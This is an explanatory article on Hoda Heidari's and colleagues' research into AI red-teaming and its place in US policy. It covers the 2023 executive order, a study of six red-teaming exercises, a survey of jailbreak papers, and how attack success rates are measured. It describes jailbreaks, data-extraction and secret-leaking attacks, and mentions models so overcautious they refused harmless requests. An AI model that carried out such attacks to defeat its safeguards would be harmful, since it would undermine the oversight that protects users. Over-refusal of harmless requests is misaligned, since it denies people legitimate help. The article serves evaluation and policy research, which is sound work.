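# Hoda Heidari on AI red-teaming and evaluation in public policy

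## The 2023 executive order and the questions it left about red-teaming

Hoda Heidari is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies how to evaluate AI systems and hold their makers to account. She and her co-authors consider red-teaming, the practice of testing a system by playing its adversary, useful for finding flaws but too loosely defined to be a general answer to the risks of generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or code). Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), with Heidari as last author, argued in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without making them much safer. The main policy document they considered was an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023.

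Heidari studied computer engineering at Sharif University of Technology, then statistics and computer science at the University of Pennsylvania, where she earned her doctorate, according to Carnegie Mellon University's profile *Hoda Heidari*. Much of her research has dealt with fairness and accountability in machine learning, including its use in education, criminal justice and social services. At Carnegie Mellon, she is the K&L Gates Career Development Assistant Professor in Ethics and Computational Technologies, a post named after a law firm, and co-chairs the university's K&L Gates Initiative in the same field. She now focuses on the risks and benefits of general-purpose AI and how to evaluate them, according to West Virginia University's biography *Hoda Heidari*. Her funders have included Meta and, through a joint program with the National Science Foundation, Amazon, both of which build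 general-purpose models.

In July 2023, before the order appeared, Heidari helped organize a workshop at Carnegie Mellon with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on putting its AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines, into practice. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU and NIST Team To Manage AI Risk*, she described the goal as translating faculty research "into positive impact in policy and practice of AI".

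Most of Heidari's work on red-teaming is joint, so its conclusions are not hers alone. The 2024 study has five authors, all at Carnegie Mellon (Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha, Wesley Deng, Zachary Lipton and Heidari). Heidari has made few statements on her own. One is the abstract of her April 2024 talk, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, which largely repeats the study's abstract and adds that she would place the findings within wider debates about evaluation and governance. Another is about a plan to regulate chatbots in Pennsylvania rather than red-teaming. "The devil is in the details," she told the Pittsburgh radio station WESA, adding that people could agree on the broad goals but someone still had to work out whether some of them were attainable.

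### Red-teaming before AI

Drawing on histories of the subject, Feffer and colleagues trace the key concepts of red-teaming back hundreds of years to warfare and religion. The term came into formal use in the US military in the 1960s, when planners used a "red team" to model the Soviet Union's behavior and a "blue team" to represent the United States.

The Pentagon later used the term more broadly. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, counted devil's advocates and independent advisory boards as red teams, alongside groups that imitated an enemy, because all of them deliberately challenge the plans and assumptions of the organization that set them up. The board called the department's record with red teams "mixed at best". Some teams failed because they lost their independence to the bureaucracy, and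 others because they were too far removed from the people making decisions. Board members who had served on red teams recalled that they were rarely given a clear objective. One of the better examples was a Navy program that had looked since the early 1970s for ways an enemy might threaten American missile submarines. Its staff had access to details of the submarines, were free to criticize, and answered to a senior official outside the submarine program who could order corrections.

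Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and that AI developers have narrowed it to searching for flaws in individual models.

In computer security, the adversary is a hacker or a hostile state. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, started a red team for information systems in 1996. The team's leader, Ruth Duggan, reported in Sandia's *Keep telling yourself* that it had found "specific weaknesses in every system". Sandia staff later taught the method to managers of government programs. *Red Teaming for Program Managers* (Robbins, Clem and colleagues, 2007) defined red teaming as authorized, adversary-based assessment for defensive purposes. "Adversary-based" means that before testing begins, the team has to decide whose attack it is imitating and what goals, skills and tools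 that adversary has. Sandia summarized this as the question "Secure from whom?" Security engineers call a written answer to that question, together with the harm being considered, a threat model.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Assessment Choices*, a fact sheet for prospective clients, distinguishes red-teaming from related services by what the client needs to know. A penetration test establishes whether and how someone can breach a system's defenses. A security audit checks systems and policies against a standard. A red team assessment suits a client who has a custom or critical system and faces capable, adaptive adversaries. AI evaluators also rely heavily on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, to compare many models on the same scale. Red-teamers give up that comparability so they can investigate whatever weaknesses they find.

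Even specialists had never drawn these boundaries clearly, so the term "red-teaming" was already loosely defined when AI companies adopted it. The fact sheet included a warning to clients that the trade had "no common lexicon", and the 2007 training slides listed penetration testing and benchmarking as *types* of red-teaming.

Duggan and a Sandia colleague, Wood, warned that red-teaming "is not an audit". Feffer and colleagues trace the warning to *Red Teaming of Advanced Information Assurance Concepts* (1999), a paper the two wrote for a military research conference in January 2000 about their experience of testing five research projects. They argued that people who mistake a red team for auditors are likely to share less about possible vulnerabilities. An auditor's finding counts against the organization, so its engineers have a reason to answer only what they are asked. A red team needs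 those engineers to point out where they suspect the design is weak, and Duggan and Wood thought the method most valuable during development, while designers can still readily make changes. The Defense Science Board also worried that a red team that leaks its findings to outsiders will lose the confidence of decision makers. These arguments don't prove that a company should keep its results from a regulator, but they do suggest that if a rule makes red-team results part of a compliance file, a company may search less hard or write less down.

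### What the order said

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order defined AI red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' cooperation. Under this definition, dedicated "red teams" most often do the testing, using adversarial methods to look for problems such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behavior, limitations, and risks from misuse.

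Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, to establish guidelines within 270 days, by late July 2024, that would enable developers to conduct red-teaming tests. The guidelines were to include procedures and processes, mainly for developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. They did not cover AI inside national security systems. Biden also directed NIST, in a separate clause, to start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, so the drafters evidently saw red-teaming as one method among several.

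The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require companies developing such models to report the results of their red-team tests to the government and describe the steps they had taken in response. Until Commerce set technical criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

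The order's general definition of red-teaming is partly defensible, because the detail was NIST's job. The order also named four subjects on which companies had to report in the meantime: help for non-state actors seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could replicate itself. But the reporting duty was due about six months before the guidance, and during those months companies had to hand over the results of "any" relevant red-teaming they had conducted, which is a weaker demand than requiring them to test. The interim list also omitted discriminatory output, which the definition mentions by name.

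### A chatbot that "was red-teamed"

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, noted in *Red Teaming for Gen AI Harms* that every major model developer now claims to do some form of red-teaming. But a company that reports its new chatbot "was red-teamed" could be describing either of two very different exercises, both of which would satisfy the order's definition. In the first, a hypothetical exercise, ten employees follow a two-day plan for provoking the finished chatbot into insulting its users, with every filter switched on, and then send a memo to the product team. Anthropic carried out the second in 2023. Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours probing whether the company's model could help someone cause harm by biological means. Staff taught the experts how to get around the model's restrictions and gave them an interface without the monitoring that covers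 the public product.

The company's sentence would be true in either case, so a regulator who had only that sentence would not know which harms the testers had looked for. Ten people collecting insults learn nothing about biological weapons, and a biosecurity exercise doesn't test whether the model treats job applicants fairly. The regulator also would not know who the testers were, since the definition allows employees, outside specialists and members of the public.

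Which version of a model testers can access matters just as much. They need the underlying model to judge how dangerous it would be if somebody defeated its filters, and the filtered product to judge how well the filters work. Microsoft's staff tested both when they built Bing Chat on OpenAI's GPT-4, and concluded that both were necessary.

The order's definition of red-teaming covered finding flaws but did not specify what testers had to record, who could read those records, or whether anyone had to fix the flaws before release. A separate reporting requirement did cover the company's response, but it applied only to the most powerful models and set no minimum level of performance.

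Feffer and colleagues raised most of these questions about the order's wording and also asked a larger one: is red-teaming enough on its own to assess an AI system and, if not, what should accompany it? They questioned whether red-teaming was concrete enough to write rules around ("the stuff of policy") or better suited to rallying people ("the stuff of vibes").

### Others who raised the point in 2023

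Researchers at Data & Society, a nonprofit institute that studies the social effects of technology, saw the difficulty before Heidari and her co-authors did. In August 2023 they watched some 2,200 people attack eight language models at the DEF CON hacker convention, in an event with White House support. Within days, *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf, 2023) questioned the enthusiasm for the method. In October, *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) made a fuller case, which depended on the kind of harm at issue.

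They argued that red-teaming works when everyone can agree that the testers have found a flaw. One of the 21 challenges at DEF CON was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, and over a thousand of the more than 2,000 submissions succeeded. That is clearly a failure of the model, but people who disagree about what "fairness" means will also disagree about whether an output violates it. The organizers had also fixed the challenges in advance, so participants could not discover problems that nobody had foreseen, and some participants doubted that the event counted as red-teaming at all.

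Friedler and colleagues warned against using red-teaming as a seal of approval, and wanted it used alongside impact assessments, external audits and public consultation. They also wanted outside groups to have full access to the systems and the findings to be public. Publishing the findings is in tension with the older security advice about candor. Meeting both aims in a single exercise will be hard, but a company could run one exercise privately to fix its product and open another to outsiders.

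Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had a different complaint about the same convention. Participants had attacked the models almost entirely by typing prompts, which the analysts thought was more like stress-testing software than breaking into it. An actual attacker might steal the model or corrupt its training data. The analysts told regulators that a testing requirement without a shared definition of red-teaming could be interpreted in many ways. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, a later CSET analysis, explained that a red team can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are no others, so its results are a snapshot under particular conditions.

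The day after Biden signed the order, Axios reported in *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023) that some security experts feared policymakers were relying too heavily on red teams. There is little evidence, though, that many security experts shared this concern. Two of the three people quoted, Brian Chen and Ranjit Singh, worked at Data & Society, and Singh had co-written the October brief. Chen argued that the popularity of red-teaming had pushed other means of accountability aside. The only security specialist quoted by name was David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor who also ran a security testing company. He wanted attention to move from a model's outputs to the algorithms and data behind them. His objection was more technical than Chen's, and it should not be attributed to Heidari merely because she and Brumley share an employer.

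Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had formed an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, which published *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) in the same month as the order. In it, the members conceded "a lack of clarity on how to define 'AI red teaming'". The companies had reason to want credit for their testing, so this concession is harder to dismiss than the same words from a critic. They defined red-teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. Their examples ranged from weekly sessions of Microsoft staff to a Google DeepMind experiment in which one language model wrote hostile questions for another. Microsoft acknowledged that its sessions did not replace measurement at scale, and Anthropic described red-teaming as "presently more art than science". Feffer and colleagues quoted the concession in the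 introduction to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, released as a preprint in January 2024, and went through the forum's examples to see what the companies had actually done.

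## The 2024 study of how AI red-teaming was done

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examines what organizations did when they said they had red-teamed a model. Feffer and colleagues studied public reports of six exercises, surveyed 104 research papers, and read the comments that companies, nonprofit groups and individuals had sent to NIST about its work under Executive Order 14110. They published the final version in 2024 at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Their findings cover red-teaming done from 2021 to early 2024, on models that developers have since replaced.

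The six exercises were Microsoft's test of Bing Chat, OpenAI's test of GPT-4, DeepMind's test of its language model Gopher, Anthropic's tests of Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the public event at DEF CON. For each one, the authors asked what the organization meant by red-teaming, who the testers were, what resources and which version of the model they had, what harms they looked for, and what happened afterward. Two authors then separately reviewed the notes for common themes.

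### What the six exercises found

Microsoft and OpenAI worked in rounds, using early results to decide where to look next, while the other exercises had a single round. Anthropic's work on Claude 2 had the specific aim of investigating national security risks. Broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behavior, were more common.

Feffer and colleagues found three kinds of team: hand-picked experts in subjects such as law, health care or national security; crowds recruited through paid-task websites or at a live event; and language models that wrote hostile prompts. Experts had the most freedom. Two of the exercises lasted six to seven months before the model's release, whereas crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task. The automated teams could produce prompts in bulk, but they relied on a classifier, a program that labels replies as offensive or not. Developers had trained it on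 an existing collection of conversations, so it could detect only the kinds of offense in that collection.

Testers given vague instructions and a time limit tend to go for harms that are easy to produce. Suppose a tester has 40 minutes and is told to make the model produce something harmful. Getting an insult might take five minutes. Finding out whether the model gives dangerous medical advice late in a long conversation might take the whole session and yield nothing, so the sensible choice is to collect insults. Feffer and colleagues saw this pattern in one of the crowdworker exercises, where the organizers had kept their instructions broad, hoping for variety, but some people kept returning to the same type of harm because it was easy to produce. An exercise like this can generate thousands of successful attacks and leave the harder risks untested.

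Narrow instructions have a drawback too, because testers are then likely to find only what the organizers already suspected. The authors suggested giving a crowd open-ended instructions and far more time and resources, and having experts judge what it found. Nobody had tried this combination in the six cases.

Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful output. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from its crowdworker exercise on an early model, but withheld the details of its national security work as too sensitive. No organization disclosed the full cost of its testing, although some reported what they paid crowdworkers per hour. Feffer and colleagues considered cost figures fairly safe to publish, and outsiders would need them to judge whether they could afford to run such tests.

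Every exercise found problems, but none led to a decision against releasing the model. The organizations made or proposed changes instead, often without giving specifics, so the authors frequently could not tell whether anyone had fixed the problems. The authors' explanation is that employees have a conflict of interest that makes them unlikely to recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who might recommend it have no power to enforce it. This is plausible, but it's an inference from public documents. There is also a selection effect, because a search for public reports would be less likely to find a model that a company had quietly shelved after testing.

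The same cases contain the study's best evidence for red-teaming. In all six, the models had already gone through other evaluations, such as automated toxicity scoring, human ratings and question-answering benchmarks, and red-teaming still revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods "seemed to miss". The word "seemed" is appropriate because companies choose what to report and have more reason to write up an exercise that found something.

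### The survey of 104 papers

For the survey, the authors searched academic databases for terms including "red-teaming" and "jailbreak" (a technique for getting a model to ignore its restrictions). They sorted the papers by method and kind of risk. They call a risk *dissentive* if people may disagree about what counts as harm and how serious it is. Hate speech has many definitions, for example, and some people would accept a bloody image in the right context. They call a risk *consentive* if people agree on the definition and the danger, so a properly working system should never produce the output. Their examples include leaked private information, insecure computer code and material for phishing (the use of fake messages to steal passwords or money).

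| How researchers looked for flaws | Dissentive | Consentive | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People wrote and judged prompts by hand | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| AI helped to write prompts or judge replies | 23 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 42 |
| A program altered prompts until the model failed | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Researchers targeted one component or training step | 19 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
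| Total | 69 | 19 | 14 | 2 | 104 |

About two-thirds of the papers dealt only with dissentive risks. Feffer and colleagues concluded that researchers had put "undue effort" into behavior that may be acceptable in some contexts, and too little into behavior that is never acceptable. They added that attempts to suppress contested content had made some models so cautious that they refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

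The counts do not support the word "undue". One paper may represent a few weeks' work and another a year's, and calling an amount of effort excessive requires some standard for the right amount, such as how common or severe each harm is. The authors give no such standard, and they write elsewhere that they do not consider one type of red-teaming better than another. Their search terms may also have affected the totals, because jailbreak researchers try to defeat refusals, and much of what developers train models to refuse is contested. A footnote in the study points to another difficulty. Researchers often ask models for bomb-making instructions because developers have promised that their models will refuse, so an answer shows that the safeguard is weak, whether or not the information is dangerous.

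The two categories are less distinct than their definitions imply, and the authors acknowledge this by describing a spectrum. A company's security staff might want sample phishing emails to train employees, and a programming teacher might want insecure code for students to repair. The distinction is still useful for policy because a regulator can set a pass mark for leaking credit card numbers far more easily than for fairness. Friedler and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from DEF CON.

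The papers also differed on what an attacker could do. Some researchers assumed the attacker could only type prompts, while others assumed the attacker could corrupt the training data or pay for large amounts of computing. Developers' public responses to the papers were mostly muted, but OpenAI made it harder to extract training data from ChatGPT and changed its terms of use to forbid the attack. It did so only after the researchers published their findings, which they did 90 days after first notifying the company.

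### What companies and civil society told NIST

The longer online version of *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* has an appendix on the replies to NIST's December 2023 request for public advice. Individuals and civil society organizations sent the most replies. Many individuals wrote mainly to complain about a different issue, the use of artists' work to train models without consent, and small companies often used their comments to promote their products.

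Companies and civil society groups agreed that the order's definition was too vague. Google told NIST that "red-teaming" was "often used as a catch-all" for safety testing, which it called confusing. OpenAI, Mozilla and others wanted NIST to distinguish testing a model from testing a system, which includes the model, its data infrastructure, user interface and other components. OpenAI said it retested ChatGPT when it changed the product's interface, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

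They disagreed about the role of outsiders in red-teaming. Google wanted external red-teaming required or recommended only "where necessary and technologically feasible", and did not explain how to assess feasibility. It also argued that companies need not publish many of the flaws they find unless users must act or someone has maliciously exploited the flaw and affected users. Intel preferred to start with technical specialists and add other experts as needed, to control costs. Civil society groups often wanted outsiders involved from the start. Mozilla asked for independent audits and red-teaming, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wanted testers who were representative of a system's expected users.

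Feffer and colleagues accuse many technology companies of deflecting responsibility, which is harsher than some of these comments warrant. Google also asked for time to fix flaws before reporting them, as is ordinary practice in computer security. Its silence on feasibility deserves more criticism, because a company could use that exception to keep outsiders away from almost any model.

The authors treat the comments as confirmation of their own findings. The comments are good evidence that the term is vague, since companies with red-teaming experience were among those asking for guidance. But the respondents were self-selected, so their comments aren't evidence of how common these views are.

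### The conclusion and how far the evidence supports it

The authors conclude that red-teaming is neither a "silver bullet" nor "security theater", the two options in the study's subtitle. They consider it valuable as a broad term for many kinds of evaluation, and accept that companies may use it effectively in private. They call it security theater only when red-teaming, as public documents define it, is offered as the answer to every risk.

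Six cases are enough to support that conclusion, because even a few exercises with obvious gaps show that red-teaming does not cover everything. The authors add that red-teaming alone cannot address AI's environmental impact or the problems that arise when many organizations depend on the same model.

In their introduction, the authors make the stronger claim that the way people publicly discuss red-teaming serves more to "assuage regulators and other concerned parties" than to offer a solution. They did not study how regulators had reacted, so this is an opinion. Biden's order is some evidence against it, since he also told NIST to work on benchmarks and auditing.

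Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that they could analyze only what organizations had disclosed, which is the study's main weakness. They found the six cases by searching for reports and news stories and do not present them as representative. Five of the six came from AI developers, including two from Anthropic. The study is therefore better evidence about what the public could learn about red-teaming than about how well companies did it. That is still a serious finding for policy, because outsiders have no grounds for confidence in work that is not disclosed.

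They wanted every report on an exercise to state at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the organization did about the findings, and what other evaluations it had done. They also wrote a longer list of questions for testers.

### What developers have disclosed since

OpenAI and Microsoft have since published fuller accounts of their methods, and both accounts cite the 2024 study. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) agrees that red-teaming on its own is "not a panacea". The agreement is not entirely independent, because Lama Ahmad had spoken on a panel that Heidari moderated, and the OpenAI authors thank Feffer for advice.

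They explain how OpenAI matches testers to a model. For GPT-4, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. They also explain how timing limits what testers can learn. Results from an early version without safeguards may be obsolete by the time the product is ready, and by the time testers can try the released product, the public is already using it.

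Some of their examples show how OpenAI responded to flaws that testers found. Testers of GPT-4o discovered that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice, and OpenAI developed a safeguard and an automated test for the problem. Others found a way to get sexual images past the filters on a DALL-E system, and the company strengthened the filters before deployment. So red-teaming changed a product before release, although Ahmad and colleagues do not report that it delayed the launch. They also write that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds", a notable concession because OpenAI has so far decided for itself how much risk is acceptable.

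*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) covers far more exercises. Microsoft's AI red team had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. For every attack, the team records the system tested, the person the testers are imitating, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. That person need not be hostile, and in one operation the testers played users in emotional distress. In another, they gave an image generator prompts that didn't specify people's gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss, ran each prompt 50 times and counted the genders in the pictures. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to obtain it.

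Their experience is also relevant to the difference between dissentive and consentive risks. They write that traditional security flaws are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to grade. But when a prompt produces offensive content, testers may not know how often it would do so again, why it worked, or whether everyone would consider the result harmful.

Only one of Microsoft's five detailed case studies includes a completed repair. The testers found that a video-processing product used an outdated component that might let an attacker reach internal resources, and the product's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Microsoft's red team is responsible only for finding risks, and product teams for fixing them, which may explain why the other four case studies don't describe a completed repair.

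Neither company discloses what its testing cost or how often the results delayed a release, so these accounts cover method more fully than consequences. Bullwinkel and colleagues still list standard reporting as an open question. According to CSET (2025), participants from universities, government and industry at a December 2024 workshop acknowledged that there were still no established best practices, and wanted more transparency. The 2024 finding that no exercise stopped a release is based on six early cases and does not show how developers treat test results in 2026.

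### Whether the results can be compared

Standard reports would help regulators only if their numbers meant the same thing. The most common number is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge (a person or a program) counts as producing the unwanted behavior. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and four colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue that people often compare these rates when the evidence doesn't allow it.

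They set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately. One published comparison that fails the first condition gave a new jailbreak method a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an older one. The researchers had generated 392 responses per request with the new method and picked the one most likely to count as a success, but had generated only one per request with the old method. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. When *p* is 1% and *K* is 392, that chance is 98%.

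Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They gave one of Meta's Llama 2 models 160 supposedly harmful requests without any jailbreak, sampling 50 responses to each at a raised randomness setting. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that repeated attempts may explain much of the success attributed to sophisticated jailbreaks.

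Many of those 160 requests were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests in the category for prohibited political activities, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would be acceptable. A high success rate on such a list is therefore poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

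Errors by the judge can also make equally safe systems look different. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

A judge that is 80% accurate on two systems can give them different failure rates even if both actually fail half the time. If it catches 90% of real failures on one system and wrongly flags 30% of safe replies, the measured rate will be 60%. If it catches 76% on the other and wrongly flags 16%, the measured rate will be 46%. Dissentive risks make this worse. The authors cite Feffer and colleagues on this point, because unless someone has defined hate speech, there is no correct answer to check the judge against.

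This affects the kind of reporting that Biden's order required. A company could tell the government that new safeguards had cut its attack success rate from 40% to 10%, when the drop came only from making fewer attempts per request or switching to a more lenient judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the behavior and the attacker in advance, checking that the test requests are harmful, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each system. They exempt red-teaming that aims only to show that a flaw exists, because one reproducible example is enough for that.

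A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Bandana Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research lab, accepts the criticism of success rates but rejects the inference that safety tests are nearly worthless. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a test that finds no harm should change someone's mind. Suppose a model produces a certain harm in either 1% or 0.5% of responses. If 520 independent prompts produce no harm, the odds shift by a factor of almost 14 toward the lower rate. If the two possible rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

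A benchmark of ordinary size can therefore support claims about common harms but offers almost no reassurance about very rare ones, which may include the catastrophic misuse that most worried the drafters of the order. Kaur does not claim to know how rare any particular catastrophic harm is. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list of prompts, but only if their methods succeed much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones, because an attack that works on nearly every model reveals little about which ones are dangerous.

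## Proposals for better red-teaming, 2024 to 2025

Feffer and colleagues used the gaps they had found to write a question bank, a list of questions for an organization to answer before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. They offered it as a starting point for discussion. They left it to later research to test the questions in practice and write a rubric for judging the answers.

### The question bank

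Before testing begins, the organization should specify exactly what testers will attack, including the version of the model, the safeguards already in place, the stage of development and, if the model is already public, the conditions of its release. It should also state its threat model and its goal, which might be to illustrate a few possible flaws, search for a broad range of them, or assess the risk of a specific one, such as the model giving out a recipe for explosives. If it focuses on one flaw, it should explain why it chose that flaw and how much risk it would accept. If nobody sets that limit in advance, managers can look at the results and then decide that whatever the testers found was tolerable.

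The organization should also say what it will compare the results with, and whether someone else could repeat the exercise. It should explain how it picked the testers, how many come from outside, what expertise and blind spots they have, and what they gain or lose by taking part.

For the exercise itself, Feffer and colleagues ask about time, computing power, instructions, access to the model, and the methods and automated tools that testers may use. They also ask whether these resources realistically match the adversary's. The choice of tools can steer a test as much as the instructions do. CSET analysts give the example of a team testing a bank's security. Lockpicks help with the doors, but they may make employees suspicious and spoil an attempt to trick them into letting the team in.

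Afterward, the organization should say what it is reporting, who may read the report, and why it is withholding or delaying any details. It should add up the time, money, computing power and expert help it used, and judge the results against the criteria it set at the start. Finally, it should say what fixes it proposes, how it will check that they work, who is in charge of them, and how that person will be held accountable.

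The authors want every report to cover four items: resources, success against goals, repairs and other evaluations. This list is much shorter, and a regulator could easily require it. But a company could cover all four items without saying what access its testers had or whose attack they were imitating, and a regulator would need both facts to interpret the rest.

Anthropic's crowdworker exercise, which Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the company described in 2022, is a good case for applying the questions. It is the only one of the six exercises in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whose organizers released every attack.

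| Question | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| What were the testers looking for? | Harmful text in general, including offensive language and personal information |
| Who were they? | Paid crowdworkers |
| How much time did they have? | Roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task |
| What access did they have? | They could send prompts and read replies, but not inspect the model's internals |
| What did the organizers publish? | All 38,961 attacks |
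| What did the exercise cost? | The hourly pay, but not the total |
| How much risk was acceptable? | No limit stated |
| Who was accountable for repairs? | Nobody named |

The record is fullest on what happened during the exercise. An outsider can read the attacks, sort them by type of harm and see how unevenly the crowdworkers covered the possibilities. The size of the collection measures effort, but without a limit on acceptable risk, nobody can say whether the model passed. The record also reveals little about determined attackers, because a person with less than an hour and a broad instruction is more like a curious customer. A reader can see from the attacks that a subject is missing, but not whether the company left it out on purpose. Feffer and colleagues wanted reports to name any significant risks that a team had knowingly left untested.

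### Advice to NIST

In late February 2024, Heidari helped organize a one-day workshop at Carnegie Mellon to support NIST in writing the guidelines that Biden's order required. The speakers included academics, NIST official Elham Tabassi, and people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In March, the organizers summarized the workshop in a Carnegie Mellon white paper, *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024).

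Heidari's talk presented the six cases and proposed a version of the question bank as criteria for effective guidelines. She asked explicitly whether the artifact was the model in isolation or the broader system around it, whereas the 2024 study dealt mainly with models. She also asked who could verify the reports, and whether the organization had planned to follow the red-teaming with "blue-teaming", in which a blue team would propose ways to reduce the risks the red team had identified. Planning this step early helps because managers would have to commit staff to repairs before they knew how awkward the findings were. Heidari ended by warning that red-teaming should be neither the sole focus of risk management nor a replacement for it.

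The white paper rarely names the speaker behind an opinion, so there is no basis for attributing the three panels' views to Heidari, although she moderated the panel on policy and law. Panelists from industry leaned toward testing whole systems as well as individual models, and one wanted legislation to standardize the practice. Researchers on another panel worried about the distress that extreme content could cause testers. They also asked whether red-teaming had to involve an adversary or could simply mean looking for flaws. The policy panel discussed giving companies dedicated processes for disclosing flaws, and creating a central body for reporting AI problems, modeled on the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which handles reports of computer security flaws.

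Heidari's public remarks that year were mostly questions. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Supports NIST Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI*, she said it was unclear what role red-teaming could play "in the future evaluation and regulation of generative AI". She raised the same doubt in the abstract of her April talk, also titled *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. In December, at a workshop on adversarial machine learning at the NeurIPS conference, she asked how to conduct red-teaming so that it yields "valid, reliable, and actionable results". In the science of measurement, a valid test measures what it is supposed to, and a reliable one gives similar results when repeated. She also promised an agenda for future research. Her wording suggests a growing interest in measurement, though a short abstract is weak evidence of a change in emphasis.

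### What NIST and other agencies adopted

In July 2024, NIST published its Generative AI Profile, a voluntary companion to its risk management framework. The profile defined red-teaming much as Biden's order had, but gave more detail on who should do the testing. It described four arrangements: members of the public, specialists, a combination of the two, and people working with generative AI. In the combined arrangement, specialists could check or modify prompts written by members of the public, which resembles the mix of crowd and experts that Feffer and colleagues had suggested. NIST also advised organizations to analyze red-teaming results further before using them to make decisions, and noted that no formal channel existed for reporting AI incidents.

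NIST linked to the Carnegie Mellon study near this passage, so its staff evidently knew of the work, but it did not credit the workshop there. Many companies and civil society groups had also sent NIST advice on red-teaming, so the overlap doesn't show that Heidari or the panels changed the guidance. The passage also omits some of the most demanding points: a written threat model, a limit on acceptable risk and a named person responsible for repairs.

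Six months later, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute within NIST, warned that organizations may be unable to simulate the time, infrastructure and rare expertise available to a malicious actor. Some realistic tests, such as trying to make a volatile substance, would also be dangerous or unethical. For the gravest harms, then, the answer to the question about matching the adversary's resources will often be no. The draft also pointed out that a model is only one element of the risk, because causing harm often takes physical equipment and a chain of other tasks, and existing controls on materials may matter more than anything the model does.

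In *AI Red Teaming*, a November 2024 blog post, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) urged AI evaluators to "avoid reinventing the wheel" and to use what software testers already knew. It treated red-teaming as one part of the much older discipline of software testing. It also defined AI red-teaming as *third-party* evaluation, which would exclude exercises by a company's own employees, even though these would have satisfied Biden's order. More than a year after the order, US agencies still disagreed about what the term covered.

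### The turn to cybersecurity

In 2025, Heidari and her co-authors made their own case for borrowing from computer security. They first reviewed the literature in *What Can Generative AI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Publications* page dates to July 2025. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) then used the review's results to argue that AI red-teaming is a specialized branch of cyber red-teaming and that the two kinds of team should merge. Heidari is the last of that paper's seven authors.

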